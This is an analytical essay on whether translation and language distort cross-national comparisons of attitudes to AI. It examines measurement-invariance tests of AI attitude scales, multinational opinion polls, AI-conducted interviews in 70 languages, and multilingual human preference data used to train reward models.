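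Translation is a more likely cause of the failed invariance test for the AI Attitude Scale, which has four statements rated from 1 to 10: AI will improve my life, AI will improve my work, I will use AI in the future, and AI is positive for humanity. *Measurement invariance of the artificial intelligence attitude scale* (Talik, Talik and Grassini, 2025) compared 511 Poles with 230 Britons and 300 Americans. Requiring equal loadings lowered the CFI, a measure of fit, by only 0.003, but it raised the RMSEA, a measure of misfit, by more than the researchers allowed. They therefore let the fourth statement's loading differ between countries, which gave partial metric invariance. Requiring equal intercepts then lowered the CFI by 0.025, and scalar invariance failed.

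Talik and colleagues attribute the trouble with the fourth statement to culture, because it is about humanity while the other three are about the respondent's own life, and people in different countries may disagree about what is good for humanity. But the Polish statement also differs from the English one in making two claims, separated by a slash, that AI technology is positive for humanity and that it "brings humanity benefits". A Pole who expects some benefits but greater harms could accept the second claim and reject the first. The Polish interviews also took place later than the British and American ones, whose data Talik and colleagues took from the study that introduced the scale.

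The third failure comes from a 26-item scale of how transparent a robot's behaviour seems. In *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots*, Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2024) analysed answers from 901 of the 927 people they recruited, who responded in English, German or Italian. Equal loadings lowered the CFI by 0.004, and the researchers accepted metric invariance. They rejected scalar invariance because of a chi-square test, which is weak evidence on its own. Their table gives a CFI of 0.906 for both levels, but this looks like a mistake because the chi-square values beside it imply a CFI of about 0.893 at the scalar level. That is a fall of 0.013, so the scale also fails by the usual rule.

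Angelopoulos and colleagues still compare the languages, and report that people who answered in German rated the robot as more transparent than those who answered in English, by about 0.3 points out of 7. They argue that partial invariance can allow such comparisons, but this would require a model showing which items are comparable, and they do not report one.

### A scale that passed

The scale that passed measures how confident people are that they can learn to use AI. *Mapping AI learning readiness self-efficacy worldwide* (Oksanen, Osma and colleagues, 2026) reports responses to its five statements from 12 countries (Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Poland, Portugal, Japan, Australia, South Africa, Brazil and the United States). The cross-country test used 12 national samples with 13,796 responses in total, while the full dataset of 20,173 includes several extra Finnish samples.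 Requiring equal loadings across countries lowered the CFI by 0.001, and requiring equal intercepts lowered it by 0.009, just inside the limit.

The same researchers also compared five Finnish samples, some drawn only from working people. Everyone read the questions in Finnish, yet requiring equal intercepts still lowered the CFI by 0.006. Some misfit therefore arises without any change of language or country, so the figure of 0.009 for 12 countries and eight languages looks less worrying.

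The pass is weaker evidence than it seems, because all five statements are favourable and begin "I'm confident in my ability to". A translation of "confident" that sounds boastful, or a national habit of agreeing, would shift the answers to all five together, and the test would miss it. A more varied scale would be more likely to fail, but its failure would show the researchers where to look for the problem.

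### Countries that share a language

Four of the 12 countries in Oksanen and colleagues' data used English, so we can roughly separate language from country. On a scale from 5 to 35, the averages were 21.7 in Ireland, 21.8 in Australia, 23.2 in the United States and 28.1 in South Africa. Across all 12 countries, the averages ran from 19.3 in Japan to 28.7 in Brazil. The countries that used English cover about two-thirds of that range of averages, and translation cannot explain any of the 6.4-point difference between Ireland and South Africa.

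The 6.4-point gap may not reflect a difference in confidence between the two populations. The South African respondents were about 15 years younger on average, but within these countries an age difference of that size is associated with a difference of only about one point. Sampling may matter more. Oksanen and colleagues acknowledge that their Brazilian and South African samples, which had the two highest averages, leaned towards people with more education and better access to digital technology. English is also not a first language for many South Africans, so the readiness to say yes that Hu and colleagues found in Italians reading English could have raised their scores.

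Brazil and Portugal offer a second comparison, but it is less clean because each country had its own version of the Portuguese questionnaire. Brazil averaged 28.7 and Portugal 25.2, higher than all the other countries except South Africa. The Portuguese wording may be easy to agree with, or the two populations may be more confident than the French or the Japanese. The data cannot separate these explanations.

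Britons and Americans also both answered the AI Attitude Scale in English. Americans scored higher on all four statements, by between 0.44 points (improving work) and 0.95 points (future use). The gap between Poles and Britons ranged from 0.29 points higher for Poles (improving life) to 0.36 points higher for Britons (future use). The gap therefore varied across statements by 0.51 points between the two groups reading English, compared with 0.65 points between Poles and Britons. With a few hundred people per country, some of this variation is chance, but it suggests that scalar invariance might have failed even without a translation. Talik and colleagues don't report a separate test of Britain against the United States, which would have been the most direct way to find out.

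An average can also mislead when intercepts differ, as with the Polish and British figures. Poles and Britons have nearly the same average over the four statements, 5.46 and 5.48, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

### Tests across gender or field of study

Most teams that translate a scale of attitudes to AI collect data in only one country. In *Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, Li, Chong and colleagues (2026) produced a Chinese version of the ATTARI-12, a 12-item scale of attitudes to AI, and gave it to 920 undergraduates at one university in southwestern China. They tested invariance between men and women and between students of science and technology and students of the humanities and social sciences. Constraining the intercepts to be equal across groups lowered the CFI by 0.002 for gender and 0.005 for field of study. They conclude that average scores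 can be compared between men and women and, with some caution, between the two academic groups.

These results do not show that scores can be compared across languages. If the Chinese translation of a statement is easier to agree with than the English, it raises men's and women's answers alike. The scale would then pass the test between men and women, but a comparison of Chinese and British students would still contain the whole error. A test between groups who read the same translation detects a fault only if it affects one group more, for instance if science students recognise a technical term that others misunderstand.

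*Adaptation and Psychometric Properties of an Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence Scale (AIAS-4)* tested the AI Attitude Scale on Peruvian nurses. Requiring equal intercepts for men and women lowered the CFI by only 0.005, well within the limit. But the scale's four statements failed when tested across Poland, Britain and the United States.

Researchers have a practical reason to test scales across genders rather than languages, since nearly every sample contains men and women, while a comparison between languages needs a second survey. Yamaguchi and colleagues designed their Japanese scale for cross-cultural research but surveyed only people in Japan. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) compared answers about different applications of AI and found partial scalar invariance. This result supports comparing perceived threats between applications, but not between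 translations of the scale.

In the following table, the fall is the drop in CFI when the intercepts become equal.

| Scale and source | Sample | Languages | Groups compared | Items | Fall | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, one attitude (Jungherr and colleagues) | 7,903 people | English, Chinese, Finnish, French, German, Italian, Spanish | 9 countries | 6 | 0.015 | Metric |
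| Military AI, two attitudes (same study) | 7,903 people | As above | 9 countries | 6 | 0.009 | Scalar, borderline |
| AI Attitude Scale (Talik and colleagues) | 1,041 people | English, Polish | Poland, UK, US | 4 | 0.025 | Partial metric |
| Robot transparency (Angelopoulos and colleagues) | 901 people | English, German, Italian | 3 languages | 26 | About 0.013, recalculated | Metric |
| AI learning confidence (Oksanen and colleagues) | 13,796 people | English, Finnish, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Polish, Portuguese | 12 countries | 5 | 0.009 | Scalar |
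| AI learning confidence (same study) | Finnish adults | Finnish | 5 samples | 5 | 0.006 | Scalar and stricter |
| ATTARI-12 (Li and colleagues) | 920 students | Chinese | Men and women | 12 | 0.002 | Scalar |
| ATTARI-12 (same study) | 920 students | Chinese | Fields of study | 12 | 0.005 | Scalar, at least partial |

The fall is at least 0.009 in every test between languages and at most 0.006 in every test within a single language. Translation errors would produce this pattern, but the groups that read different languages also live in different countries, so the pattern cannot show that translation is the cause.

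The Chinese ATTARI-12 might not reach even the configural level in a comparison with the original. Its items are meant to cover thoughts, feelings and behaviour, but Li and colleagues could not separate these three in the Chinese answers, where the items divided into positive and negative ones instead. *Adaptation of the Japanese Version of the 12-Item Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence* found much the same division among Japanese medical trainees, with a CFI of 0.914 for two factors and 0.804 for one. Li and colleagues suggest that Chinese undergraduates judge AI mainly by emotional impressions. A simpler explanation for both results is that some people tend to agree with whatever they read, which weakens the link between favourable and unfavourable statements.

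Some studies compare countries without testing for measurement invariance. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* reports that participants from Germany were more positive about AI than participants from Serbia by 0.56 points, or 0.78 standard deviations. Its authors urge caution because they did not assess invariance. Other kinds of checks cannot replace an invariance test. Flanders and Nungsari reran their analysis of the World Values Survey using only the 170 of 192 measures that had enough answers in every country, and the results barely changed (a correlation of 0.994). They state that this does not establish invariance between languages. Any mistranslated question among the 170 would have affected both analyses.

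### Conclusions that need only metric invariance

The robot study includes a result that is valid without scalar invariance. Angelopoulos and colleagues randomly assigned people in each language to watch a robot behave in either a more or a less transparent way, and the more transparent robot scored about 2 points higher. A constant fault in the German wording would shift both robots' scores equally, leaving this effect unchanged. But the same fault could produce the 0.3-point difference between German and English, so that difference is not reliable without scalar invariance.

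In the military survey, perceived benefits of AI were the strongest predictor of support. With other attitudes held constant, people who rated the benefits one point higher rated military uses 0.45 points higher. It is safe to conclude that the link exists, but less certain that it is equally strong in every country. Comparing its strength requires equal loadings for the benefits questions as well as the military ones, and Jungherr and colleagues report invariance tests only for the military ones. The benefits scale was also less reliable in China (0.71, where 1 would mean no random error) than in Britain (0.88). Random error in a predictor makes its link with other attitudes look weaker, so the link could look weaker in China even if it is equally strong in both countries.

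Oksanen and colleagues estimated a separate model for each of 12 countries and found in all of them that a positive attitude to AI was the best predictor of confidence in learning it. This finding doesn't depend on equal intercepts. The finding that fully autonomous killing was the least accepted military use in all nine countries doesn't depend on them either, because it compares items within each country. A bad translation could have produced the second result in one language, but is unlikely to have done so in all of them.

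Jungherr and colleagues' estimate that individual attitudes and characteristics account for 48% of the variation in support between countries is easier to misinterpret. Like the 0.45, it comes from a regression, but it relates national averages of support to national averages of the predictors. It therefore requires scalar invariance for both the support scale and the attitude scales among the predictors. If a translation inflated both perceived benefits and support in one country, the shared error would be counted as explained variation.

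Ranking countries also requires scalar invariance. Average support was 5.39 in China and 4.61 in Britain, and the Chinese average was higher for every use, by 0.4 to 1.1 points, so one mistranslated item cannot explain the gap. But the top answer on the Chinese scale is *jiwei qiadang*, "extremely appropriate", while the top answer on the English scale is "completely appropriate". That difference affects all six items, and an invariance test could easily miss it.

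The test also leaves out people who answered "cannot assess" for all six uses, who made up 6.6% of respondents in China and 28.5% in France. Across the survey, such people tended to see fewer benefits in AI, which usually goes with lower support. The French average of 4.97 is therefore probably too high for the French public as a whole, and the real gap with China may be wider than the published one.

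Researchers can compare averages over time more reliably if they stay within one language. Oksanen and colleagues surveyed Finnish workers in late 2024 and again in early 2025, and the scale passed even the strictest test for comparing the two dates. The average fell from 23.1 to 22.8, and a constant fault in the Finnish translation would have affected both figures equally.

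## Language in multi-country surveys and interviews about AI

People in many lower- and middle-income countries give more favourable answers about AI than people in Europe and North America. Most of the evidence for this optimism gap comes from single questions, which researchers cannot test for measurement invariance. To judge how much of the gap comes from language, they have to compare results across surveys with different samples and question formats, and across countries that share a language.

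### How large the gap is

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that people in Asia and Latin America are on average more likely to think AI has more benefits than drawbacks, and to be excited about products that use it. The University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG found a similar gap when they surveyed 48,340 adults in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, reanalysed the national averages from that study and found that people in emerging economies accepted AI more readily, trusted it more and considered it more trustworthy. The differences were large.

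The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found a much smaller gap. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports whether people in 25 countries felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Nine of the countries are middle-income: Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey. The median share who were mainly concerned was 31% in these nine countries and 36% in the 16 high-income countries. The median share who were mainly excited was 16% in both groups.

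Only 19% of Indians were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 50% of Americans and 48% of Brazilians. But just 16% of Indians were mainly excited, and about a quarter gave no answer.

The eighth wave of the World Values Survey shows no simple gap between rich and poor countries either. Flanders and Nungsari sorted its 24 countries into three groups by their values, without using the AI question. Among people who called AI either good or bad for humanity, 65.7% called it good in the group made up of Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco. The figure was 57.3% in a group of ten other middle-income countries, such as Kenya, Pakistan and Peru, and 61.0% in a group of mostly rich countries that includes Japan, Sweden and the United States.

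These percentages leave out people who had not heard of AI, and there were more of them in the poorer countries. If we count them, the favourable shares fall to roughly 54%, 50% and 57%, and the mostly rich group has the highest share. This calculation is approximate because it multiplies group averages and because Morocco recorded nobody as not having heard of AI.

Region may matter more than income. In *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, Rice and Wu (2025) analysed an earlier Pew survey, conducted before ChatGPT, that asked whether AI was a good or bad thing for society. The five most favourable publics were all Asian: India (84.5%), Singapore, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (77.9%). All but India are rich. Brazil (55.4%) and Malaysia (54.3%) were close to the United States (56.3%) and Germany (54.1%). Most of the disagreement was between people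 in the same economy, as differences between the 20 economies explained only 5% to 7% of the variation in answers.

| Survey | Respondents | Question format | Are poorer countries more favourable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2019–20 (Rice and Wu) | 32,330 adults in 20 economies, by phone | Good or bad for society | India yes, Brazil and Malaysia no |
| Melbourne and KPMG, 2024–25 (Kiss and Rosa-García) | 48,340 adults in 47 countries, online | Mostly scales with 5 or 7 points | Yes |
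| World Values Survey, 2024–25 (Flanders and Nungsari) | 40,960 people in 24 countries | Good or bad for humanity | No consistent gap |
| Pew, 2025 (Poushter and colleagues) | 33,356 adults in 25 countries, mostly by phone or face to face | Concerned, excited or equally both | Less concerned, but no more excited |

### Translation and interview method

Researchers who run large surveys usually describe whom they interviewed in more detail than how they translated the questions. Van Liemt and colleagues wrote their Google survey in English and translated it into the main local language for nine countries. They piloted it with 287 people to check that the questions were understood and suited the local culture, but their description of the translation does not mention back-translation. They kept the survey in English in India and Nigeria to reduce technological barriers, because both countries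 have many languages.

That survey also asked respondents to describe in their own words what culture meant to them. Software translated their answers into English, and team members reviewed the translations before analysing them. An error in translation could have changed what a country's respondents appeared to say, even if the question was perfect.

The options for people without an opinion are a particular problem in the World Values Survey, whose translations Flanders and Nungsari could not show to be equivalent. In seven of the 24 countries, at least 10% of people said they did not know, gave no answer or were not asked. Someone who has barely heard of AI might choose "don't know" in one language and "not heard of AI" in another, depending on how the translator worded the second option. Counting "don't know" as having no view of AI changed the share of people with an opinion by 32.4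 percentage points in one country.

In Pew's 2025 survey, the interview method varied with national income. Interviewers telephoned people in 13 high-income countries and visited people in ten countries, nine of them middle-income. People may give more agreeable answers in person than by phone, which would look like a difference between high- and middle-income countries. Israel was the only high-income country with face-to-face interviews, and it had the largest share of people who were mainly excited about AI (29%). One country is not enough to show that the method affected answers, but the result is consistent with such an effect.

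Many respondents in the poorer countries also knew very little about AI. Only 48% of Kenyans said they had heard at least a little about it, yet 91% said how its growing use made them feel, so at least 43% expressed a feeling about a technology they had not reported hearing of. The same calculation gives at least 28% in India. The translator's choice of term for AI probably affects the answers of such respondents most, so translation effects may be largest in some of the countries whose optimism needs explaining.

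### Whom online surveys reach

The Melbourne–KPMG study surveyed members of online panels, while Pew interviewed the general population in most countries. This could explain much of the difference between their results. In Greece, 20% of people who are online almost constantly were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 52% of those online less often and 47% of all Greeks. If a panel were drawn equally from the two groups, 36% of its members would be mainly concerned, even with the same questionnaire and no change in anyone's opinion. The gap is unusually wide in Greece, but Pew found lower concern among near-constant internet users in many countries.

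The two studies also differ sharply on how familiar people are with AI. The Melbourne–KPMG study found higher adoption in many emerging economies. Poushter and colleagues found that 12% of Kenyans and 14% of Indians had heard a lot about AI, compared with about half of French and German adults, and that awareness rose with national income (a correlation of 0.81). Most likely, online panels in poorer countries reach people who use digital technology much more than the rest of the population does. Weighting the answers by age and gender would only partly correct for this.

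Results from Brazil also depend heavily on the survey. Brazilians were among the most worried people in Pew's face-to-face interviews, and in 2019–20 their views were close to those of Germans. Yet Ipsos counts Latin America among the optimistic regions, and Brazilians were the most confident of 12 nationalities in Oksanen and colleagues' study of learning to use AI, although the Brazilian sample leaned towards the educated. Nearly all these Brazilians presumably answered in Portuguese, so language can't explain why they seem hopeful in one survey and worried in another, but differences in sample and question probably can.

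Part of the gap may also be a real effect of age. Older adults were more likely than young adults to be mainly concerned in 18 of Pew's 25 countries, and countries such as Kenya and Nigeria have younger populations.

### Explanations from politics and AI literacy

Kiss and Rosa-García looked for an explanation in political institutions. They compared the Melbourne–KPMG averages with an index that rates countries' democracy from 0 to 10. People in less democratic countries were more favourable to AI, and accounting for the index reduced emerging economies' lead in favourability by 35–40%. They suggest that people used to opaque decisions by the authorities may be readier to accept them from machines. Another possibility is that people under authoritarian governments are more careful about criticising a technology the state promotes, in which case part of the gap would come from caution in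 answering.

When Kiss and Rosa-García also adjusted for demographic characteristics and AI literacy, the remaining advantage of emerging economies was small or statistically insignificant. This does not establish that the gap is real and explained by literacy, because the literacy measures include self-ratings of how well people can use AI. If people in one country tend to choose high numbers, both their literacy and their acceptance of AI will look high, and literacy will appear to explain a difference that comes from response style. A translation that makes the top answers easier to choose throughout the questionnaire will have the same effect.

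The democracy index and the literacy measures together accounted for 88% of the variation in acceptance between countries, compared with 49% for the index alone. This close fit gives some reason for confidence in the result, but a shared response style would produce it too. The analysis also had little ability to separate one cause from another, because it covered only 47 countries and used about a dozen explanatory variables.

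### How much response style could explain

Ipsos asks people whether they agree with statements about AI, so a habit of agreeing could raise its figures for both positive and negative statements. Ipsos reports that almost as many people say AI makes them nervous as say it makes them excited, and that these are often the same people. Some of them have mixed feelings, and others may agree with most statements. Pew's 2025 question has no option to agree, which may be one reason its gap is smaller.

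A simple model gives an idea of how large the habit would have to be. Suppose a share *s* of people give the favourable answer whatever they think, and a share *p* of everyone else is favourable:

observed favourable share = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *p*

In 2019–20, 56.3% of Americans with an opinion called AI good for society. If Indians had the same views but 10% of them answered favourably regardless of their views, the Indian figure would be about 61%. That share would have to be about 65% to produce the actual Indian figure of 84.5%. Response style alone is therefore very unlikely to explain India's result.

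Pew's 2025 survey allows a rough upper limit on the habit, because it asked whether people trusted four authorities to regulate AI effectively:

| Country | Own country | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% |
| Brazil | 36% | 26% | 35% | 32% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% |
| Kenya | 54% | 58% | 62% | 61% |
| Indonesia | 74% | 58% | 54% | 64% |

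In India, 27% of people said that they trusted China. Anyone who always gave the favourable answer would be among them, so such people can make up at most 27% of Indians. In the model, a share of 27% would raise the American figure from 56% to 68%, which accounts for about 12 of the 28 points between the two countries. The limit is not strict, because Indians who usually give agreeable answers may make an exception for a rival power, and the two surveys were five years apart and asked different questions.

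The Brazilian figures are low for all four authorities, so they show no general readiness to express trust. Nigerians trust three foreign powers far more than their own government, which suggests that they considered each question separately. In Kenya and Indonesia, however, every figure is at least 54%. Kenyans and Indonesians may really trust all four, but the data don't rule out a strong habit of answering favourably.

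Another clue is how well people's other views predict their opinions of AI. People who think well of science, for example, usually think well of AI. Rice and Wu measured how well such views, trust in institutions and demographics together accounted for opinions of AI in each economy, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result was 0.22 in Australia and 0.19 in the United States but only 0.06 in India.

Flanders and Nungsari trained a statistical model on 23 countries and used it to predict opinions in the 24th. Given one person with a favourable opinion and one with an unfavourable opinion, the model ranked them correctly about 65% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, the group with the highest share of favourable opinions, it ranked them correctly less than 55% of the time.

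Courtesy, misunderstanding or a loose translation could produce answers that have little to do with people's other views. But people in these countries may also have different reasons for liking AI, which is how Flanders and Nungsari interpret the pattern. Random answers to a question with two options would pull the favourable share towards 50%, so they can't explain a high share. Rice and Wu's Malaysian result is another reason for caution, because other views predicted opinions there about as badly as in India (0.07), yet only 54% of Malaysians were favourable.

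### Countries that share a language

Spain, Mexico and Argentina allow a comparison between a rich country and two poorer ones that share a language. In Pew's 2025 survey, 39% of people in Spain, 35% in Mexico and 39% in Argentina were mainly concerned about AI, while 19% in Spain and 13% in each of the other two were mainly excited. Interviewers telephoned Spaniards but visited Mexicans and Argentines, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of income. Still, it does not support the idea that differences in translation hide greater optimism in Latin America.

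English-speaking countries also differ from one another. Half of Americans and 49% of Australians were mainly concerned, compared with 39% of Britons. Italians (50%), Brazilians (48%) and Greeks (47%), who answered in other languages, were about as worried as Americans. These results weaken the idea that English speakers may have been the most pessimistic in the YouGov poll because something in the English language makes AI sound threatening.

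The Google survey used English in Nigeria, the United States and India, and answers still varied widely among them. When respondents chose the three social identities most important to their culture, 70% of Nigerians included ethnicity or tribe, compared with 33% of Americans and 25% of Indians. Across all 13 countries, the figures ranged from 12% in Italy to 74% in Indonesia, so these three countries cover nearly three-quarters of the range. Translation can't explain the differences among them, though the word "tribe" may have different associations in each country. The survey also used French in both France and Cameroon, but only 56 people answered in Cameroon, too few for a useful comparison.

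Comparing several languages within one country, such as India, Kenya, Nigeria or South Africa, would be more informative about the optimism gap. Poushter and colleagues break down their results by age, gender, education and internet use, but not by interview language. Publishing that breakdown would take Pew little effort if its interviewers recorded the language. Self-selection could still explain a difference between languages, but a large difference would justify a randomised experiment.

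Opinion can also change a great deal while the language stays the same. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of Americans were mainly concerned about AI in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. This 15-point rise is three times the 2025 gap between the median high-income and middle-income countries. Meanwhile, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), agreement that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025 in many of the 30 countries Ipsos surveyed. Comparing a 2022 poll from one country with a 2026 poll from another could therefore show a gap of this size from timing alone.

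### Interviews by an AI in 70 languages

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes a study in many more languages than any of these polls. Over one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with an account for its chatbot Claude to an interview, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. A version of Claude conducted the interviews, asking a fixed list of questions and adapting its follow-ups to the answers. It asked people what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, then whether AI had taken a step towards that vision, and whether AI could develop in ways contrary to their vision or values. Claude also classified the answers and rated the overall sentiment towards AI in each transcript from 1 to 7.

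Overall, 67% of interviewees received a positive rating of 5 or more. Anthropic also reports what it calls the rate of negative sentiment by region. This rate averages 33%, which matches the share of interviewees rated below 5, so it appears to include neutral ratings of 4. It was 35.6% in Western Europe, 34.5% in North America, 26.3% in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 24.2% in Sub-Saharan Africa. The most and least favourable regions therefore differed by about 11 points.

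Language could affect this gap at three stages, the first being the questions. A survey has one translation per language, which a reviewer can correct, but Claude words its own follow-up questions, so even two interviews in the same language differ. Over thousands of interviews, these differences should largely cancel out, unless Claude was consistently warmer in Portuguese, say, or pressed people harder about their worries in German. Anthropic has catalogued the values Claude expresses in ordinary conversations in 20 languages, but Claude as interviewer had its own instructions and might behave differently.

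Language can also affect the second stage, the answers. People were giving their opinion of AI to an AI, and norms about politeness towards an interviewer vary between languages. Someone writing in a weak second language may also write less, especially near the end. Anthropic acknowledges that interviewees may have put less effort into the later part of the interview, which included the question about concerns. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 18% of interviewees expressed no concerns, compared with 8% in North America. Some of this difference could reflect shorter answers rather than fewer worries, and comparing transcript lengths across languages would be a simple way to check.

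In the third stage, rating, Claude has to decide whether a Japanese understatement or an effusive Brazilian thank-you deserves a 4 or a 5, and the threshold for a positive rating lies between those two numbers. Suppose that 16% of the transcripts in some language deserve a 4, but Claude gives half of them a 5 because it mistakes courtesy for enthusiasm. The positive share would rise by 8 percentage points, nearly as much as the difference between Western Europe and Latin America. The numbers in this example are invented, but they illustrate how a small bias in the ratings could produce a large difference in the percentages.

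In an earlier study, Anthropic tested a sentiment classifier built on a smaller Claude model, which correctly classified 92.4% of a sample of film reviews as positive or negative. Film reviews are much easier to classify than interviews because reviewers usually make their verdict obvious, and overall accuracy doesn't show whether the errors favour one language. Anthropic's article on the interviews doesn't compare ratings across languages and refers readers to an appendix for details of its methods.

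The regional figures offer some indirect evidence that Claude did not rate transcripts very differently depending on the language. The rates were 34.5% in North America and 35.5% in Oceania, where most people speak English, and 35.6% in Western Europe and 34.0% in Southern and Eastern Europe, which have dozens of languages between them. If language had a large effect on the ratings, these four regions would probably be further apart, although errors in opposite directions could cancel out within a region. The figures are little help in judging Claude's ratings in languages where it has less training data, such as Hausa or Amharic.

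Anthropic offers several other explanations for the more positive sentiment in lower- and middle-income countries. Claude users there may be early adopters, people in emerging economies may see new technology as a way to get ahead, and AI may not yet have visibly affected their work. Users in these countries were also less worried about jobs and the economy, the concern that best predicted overall sentiment. But Claude measured both the worry and the sentiment from the same transcripts, so a brief or polite interview could make both look more favourable. Less economic worry also didn't always accompany more favourable sentiment. Interviewees in Central Asia mentioned economic worries least often (15.9%), yet their rate of negative sentiment (31.1%) was higher than in Latin America, where 18.5% mentioned such worries.

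The early-adopter explanation is particularly plausible. About 23,000 interviewees lived in North America and only about 2,000 in Sub-Saharan Africa, so the African users are probably much less typical of their own population. Everyone in the study uses Claude, so the results can't show what the general public thinks in any country.

Anthropic could separate some of these explanations with the transcripts it already has. Native speakers could rate a few hundred interviews in each major language without seeing Claude's ratings, to show whether Claude rates interviews more generously in some languages than in others. Comparing Spain with Mexico, and Portugal with Brazil, would largely hold the language constant. If the Latin Americans were still more positive by 8 or 9 points, Claude's handling of Spanish and Portuguese would be an unlikely reason.

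## Language in the human ratings used to train AI models

Language can also affect preference data, the human choices between AI responses that developers use to train models. Raters may choose differently in Korean than in English because of the translation, or because a different company hired them. A model trained on their choices may learn this difference as if it were a preference of Korean speakers.

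### From choices to rewards

A common method starts with a reward model, a second AI model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a number for how good the response is. Developers fit it to raters' choices with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x, A) is the reward for response A to prompt x, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

The probability is 50% if the two rewards are equal, 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible under this formula. Developers then train the chatbot to write responses that earn high rewards.

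When many people judge the same pair, the fitted difference in reward depends only on how they split:

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = ln(share choosing A / share choosing B)

Suppose response A is blunt and response B is polite. In this invented example, 60% of raters choose A in English, so the difference in reward between A and B is ln(60/40) = 0.41. In Korean, the translation makes A sound rude and only 45% choose it, so the difference is ln(45/55) = −0.20. The translation has lowered the difference by 0.61, and the model learns to favour politeness in Korean. It would learn the same thing if the translation were perfect and Korean raters cared more about politeness.

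Rating habits that affect both responses equally cancel out. If Brazilian raters like every response a little more, both rewards rise and the difference between them stays the same. A tendency to say yes, which distorts answers to agree/disagree questions, can therefore have little effect on a choice between two responses. For the same reason, rewards are not comparable across languages. Adding 5 to every reward for a Portuguese prompt would fit the choices equally well, so a higher average reward in Portuguese does not mean that the model serves Brazilians better.

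Careless ratings make a preference look weaker than it is. If 80% of attentive raters choose A over B, the difference in reward is 1.39. If 30% of raters in another language choose at random and the rest still choose A 80% of the time, A's share falls to 71% and the difference to 0.90. Training then produces a model that treats speakers of that language as caring less about whatever separates A from B.

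### Who rates, and in which language

The Community Alignment project of Zhang and colleagues comes closest to a controlled comparison, because its nationally representative samples all judged the same responses in translation. However, the 233,319 comparisons the team released for training come from a separate collection balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, so results from the representative samples may not hold for the training data.

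Using fixed, translated responses also lets raters in different languages judge the same answers. If developers instead let a model write new responses in each language, Hindi and English raters choose from different answers, and their choices can differ even if their preferences are the same. Zhang and colleagues found that some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi than in English.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 40,476 comparisons from the chip maker NVIDIA. Of these, 8,063 are in 13 languages other than English. Chinese makes up 30% of this multilingual part, while Korean, French and Spanish make up about 10% each. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part, with three to five judging each pair. The prompts came from real conversations with chatbots, so the Korean raters did not judge translations of what the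 English raters saw.

In *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025), two native speakers of Chinese, two of Arabic and five of Japanese rated how well AI responses suited their own culture, from 1 to 10. The researchers then paired the highest-rated response to each question with the lowest-rated. This removes differences in how generously people rate, since only the order of the responses matters. But the questions differ by language, and two people can't represent the preferences of Chinese speakers.

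Guo and colleagues had nine more people rate samples of 75 questions each, and their ratings correlated with the original ones at 0.89 to 0.93. This agreement suggests that the raters mostly judged whether a response was right about the culture rather than whether they liked it. It does not show that ratings are comparable between languages, because two Japanese raters may share a rating habit that Arab raters do not.

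PRISM, an earlier dataset from 1,500 people, instead kept the language nearly constant. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), the organisers did not formally require English, but they wrote the instructions in English and screened participants for fluency, and 99% of the texts are in English. Differences between countries in PRISM therefore can't come from translation, but they could come from the foreign-language effect or from who speaks English well. For example, Chileans who chat fluently with an AI in English are probably not typical Chilean users. In the follow-up, *PRISM-X* (2026), 6% of the 530 returning participants were born in Chile and 4.5% in Mexico.

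| Dataset | Raters | Language of the responses | Same content in each language? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment survey (Zhang and colleagues) | About 3,000 in each of five countries | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | Yes, in professional translation |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (Wang and colleagues) | More than 6,400 in 77 countries and regions | English and 13 others | No |
| CARE (Guo and colleagues) | Nine main raters | Chinese, Arabic, Japanese | No |
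| PRISM | 1,500, born in 75 countries | Almost all English | Only one main language |

### Two vendors in one dataset

HelpSteer3-Preference shows how easily the effect of language can become hard to separate from other effects. Raters scored each pair of responses from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). In the three English subsets, which cover general requests, science and programming, the most common scores were near −2 and 2. In the multilingual subset, scores clustered around 0, meaning raters more often called a response only "slightly better".

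These ratings don't establish that people hedge more in Chinese or Korean than in English, because different companies managed the raters. Scale AI recruited and managed the raters for all the English subsets, and Translated did so for the multilingual one. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgements. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts, which came from a collection of early ChatGPT conversations called ShareGPT, may have been easier, so that the two responses differed less.

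| Data | Language | Vendor | Source of prompts | Standard deviation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | English | Scale AI | WildChat | 2.04 |
| Science | English | Scale AI | WildChat | 2.06 |
| Programming | English | Scale AI | ShareGPT | 1.92 |
| Multilingual | 13 others | Translated | ShareGPT | 1.70 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (earlier dataset) | English | Not compared | ShareGPT | 1.72 |

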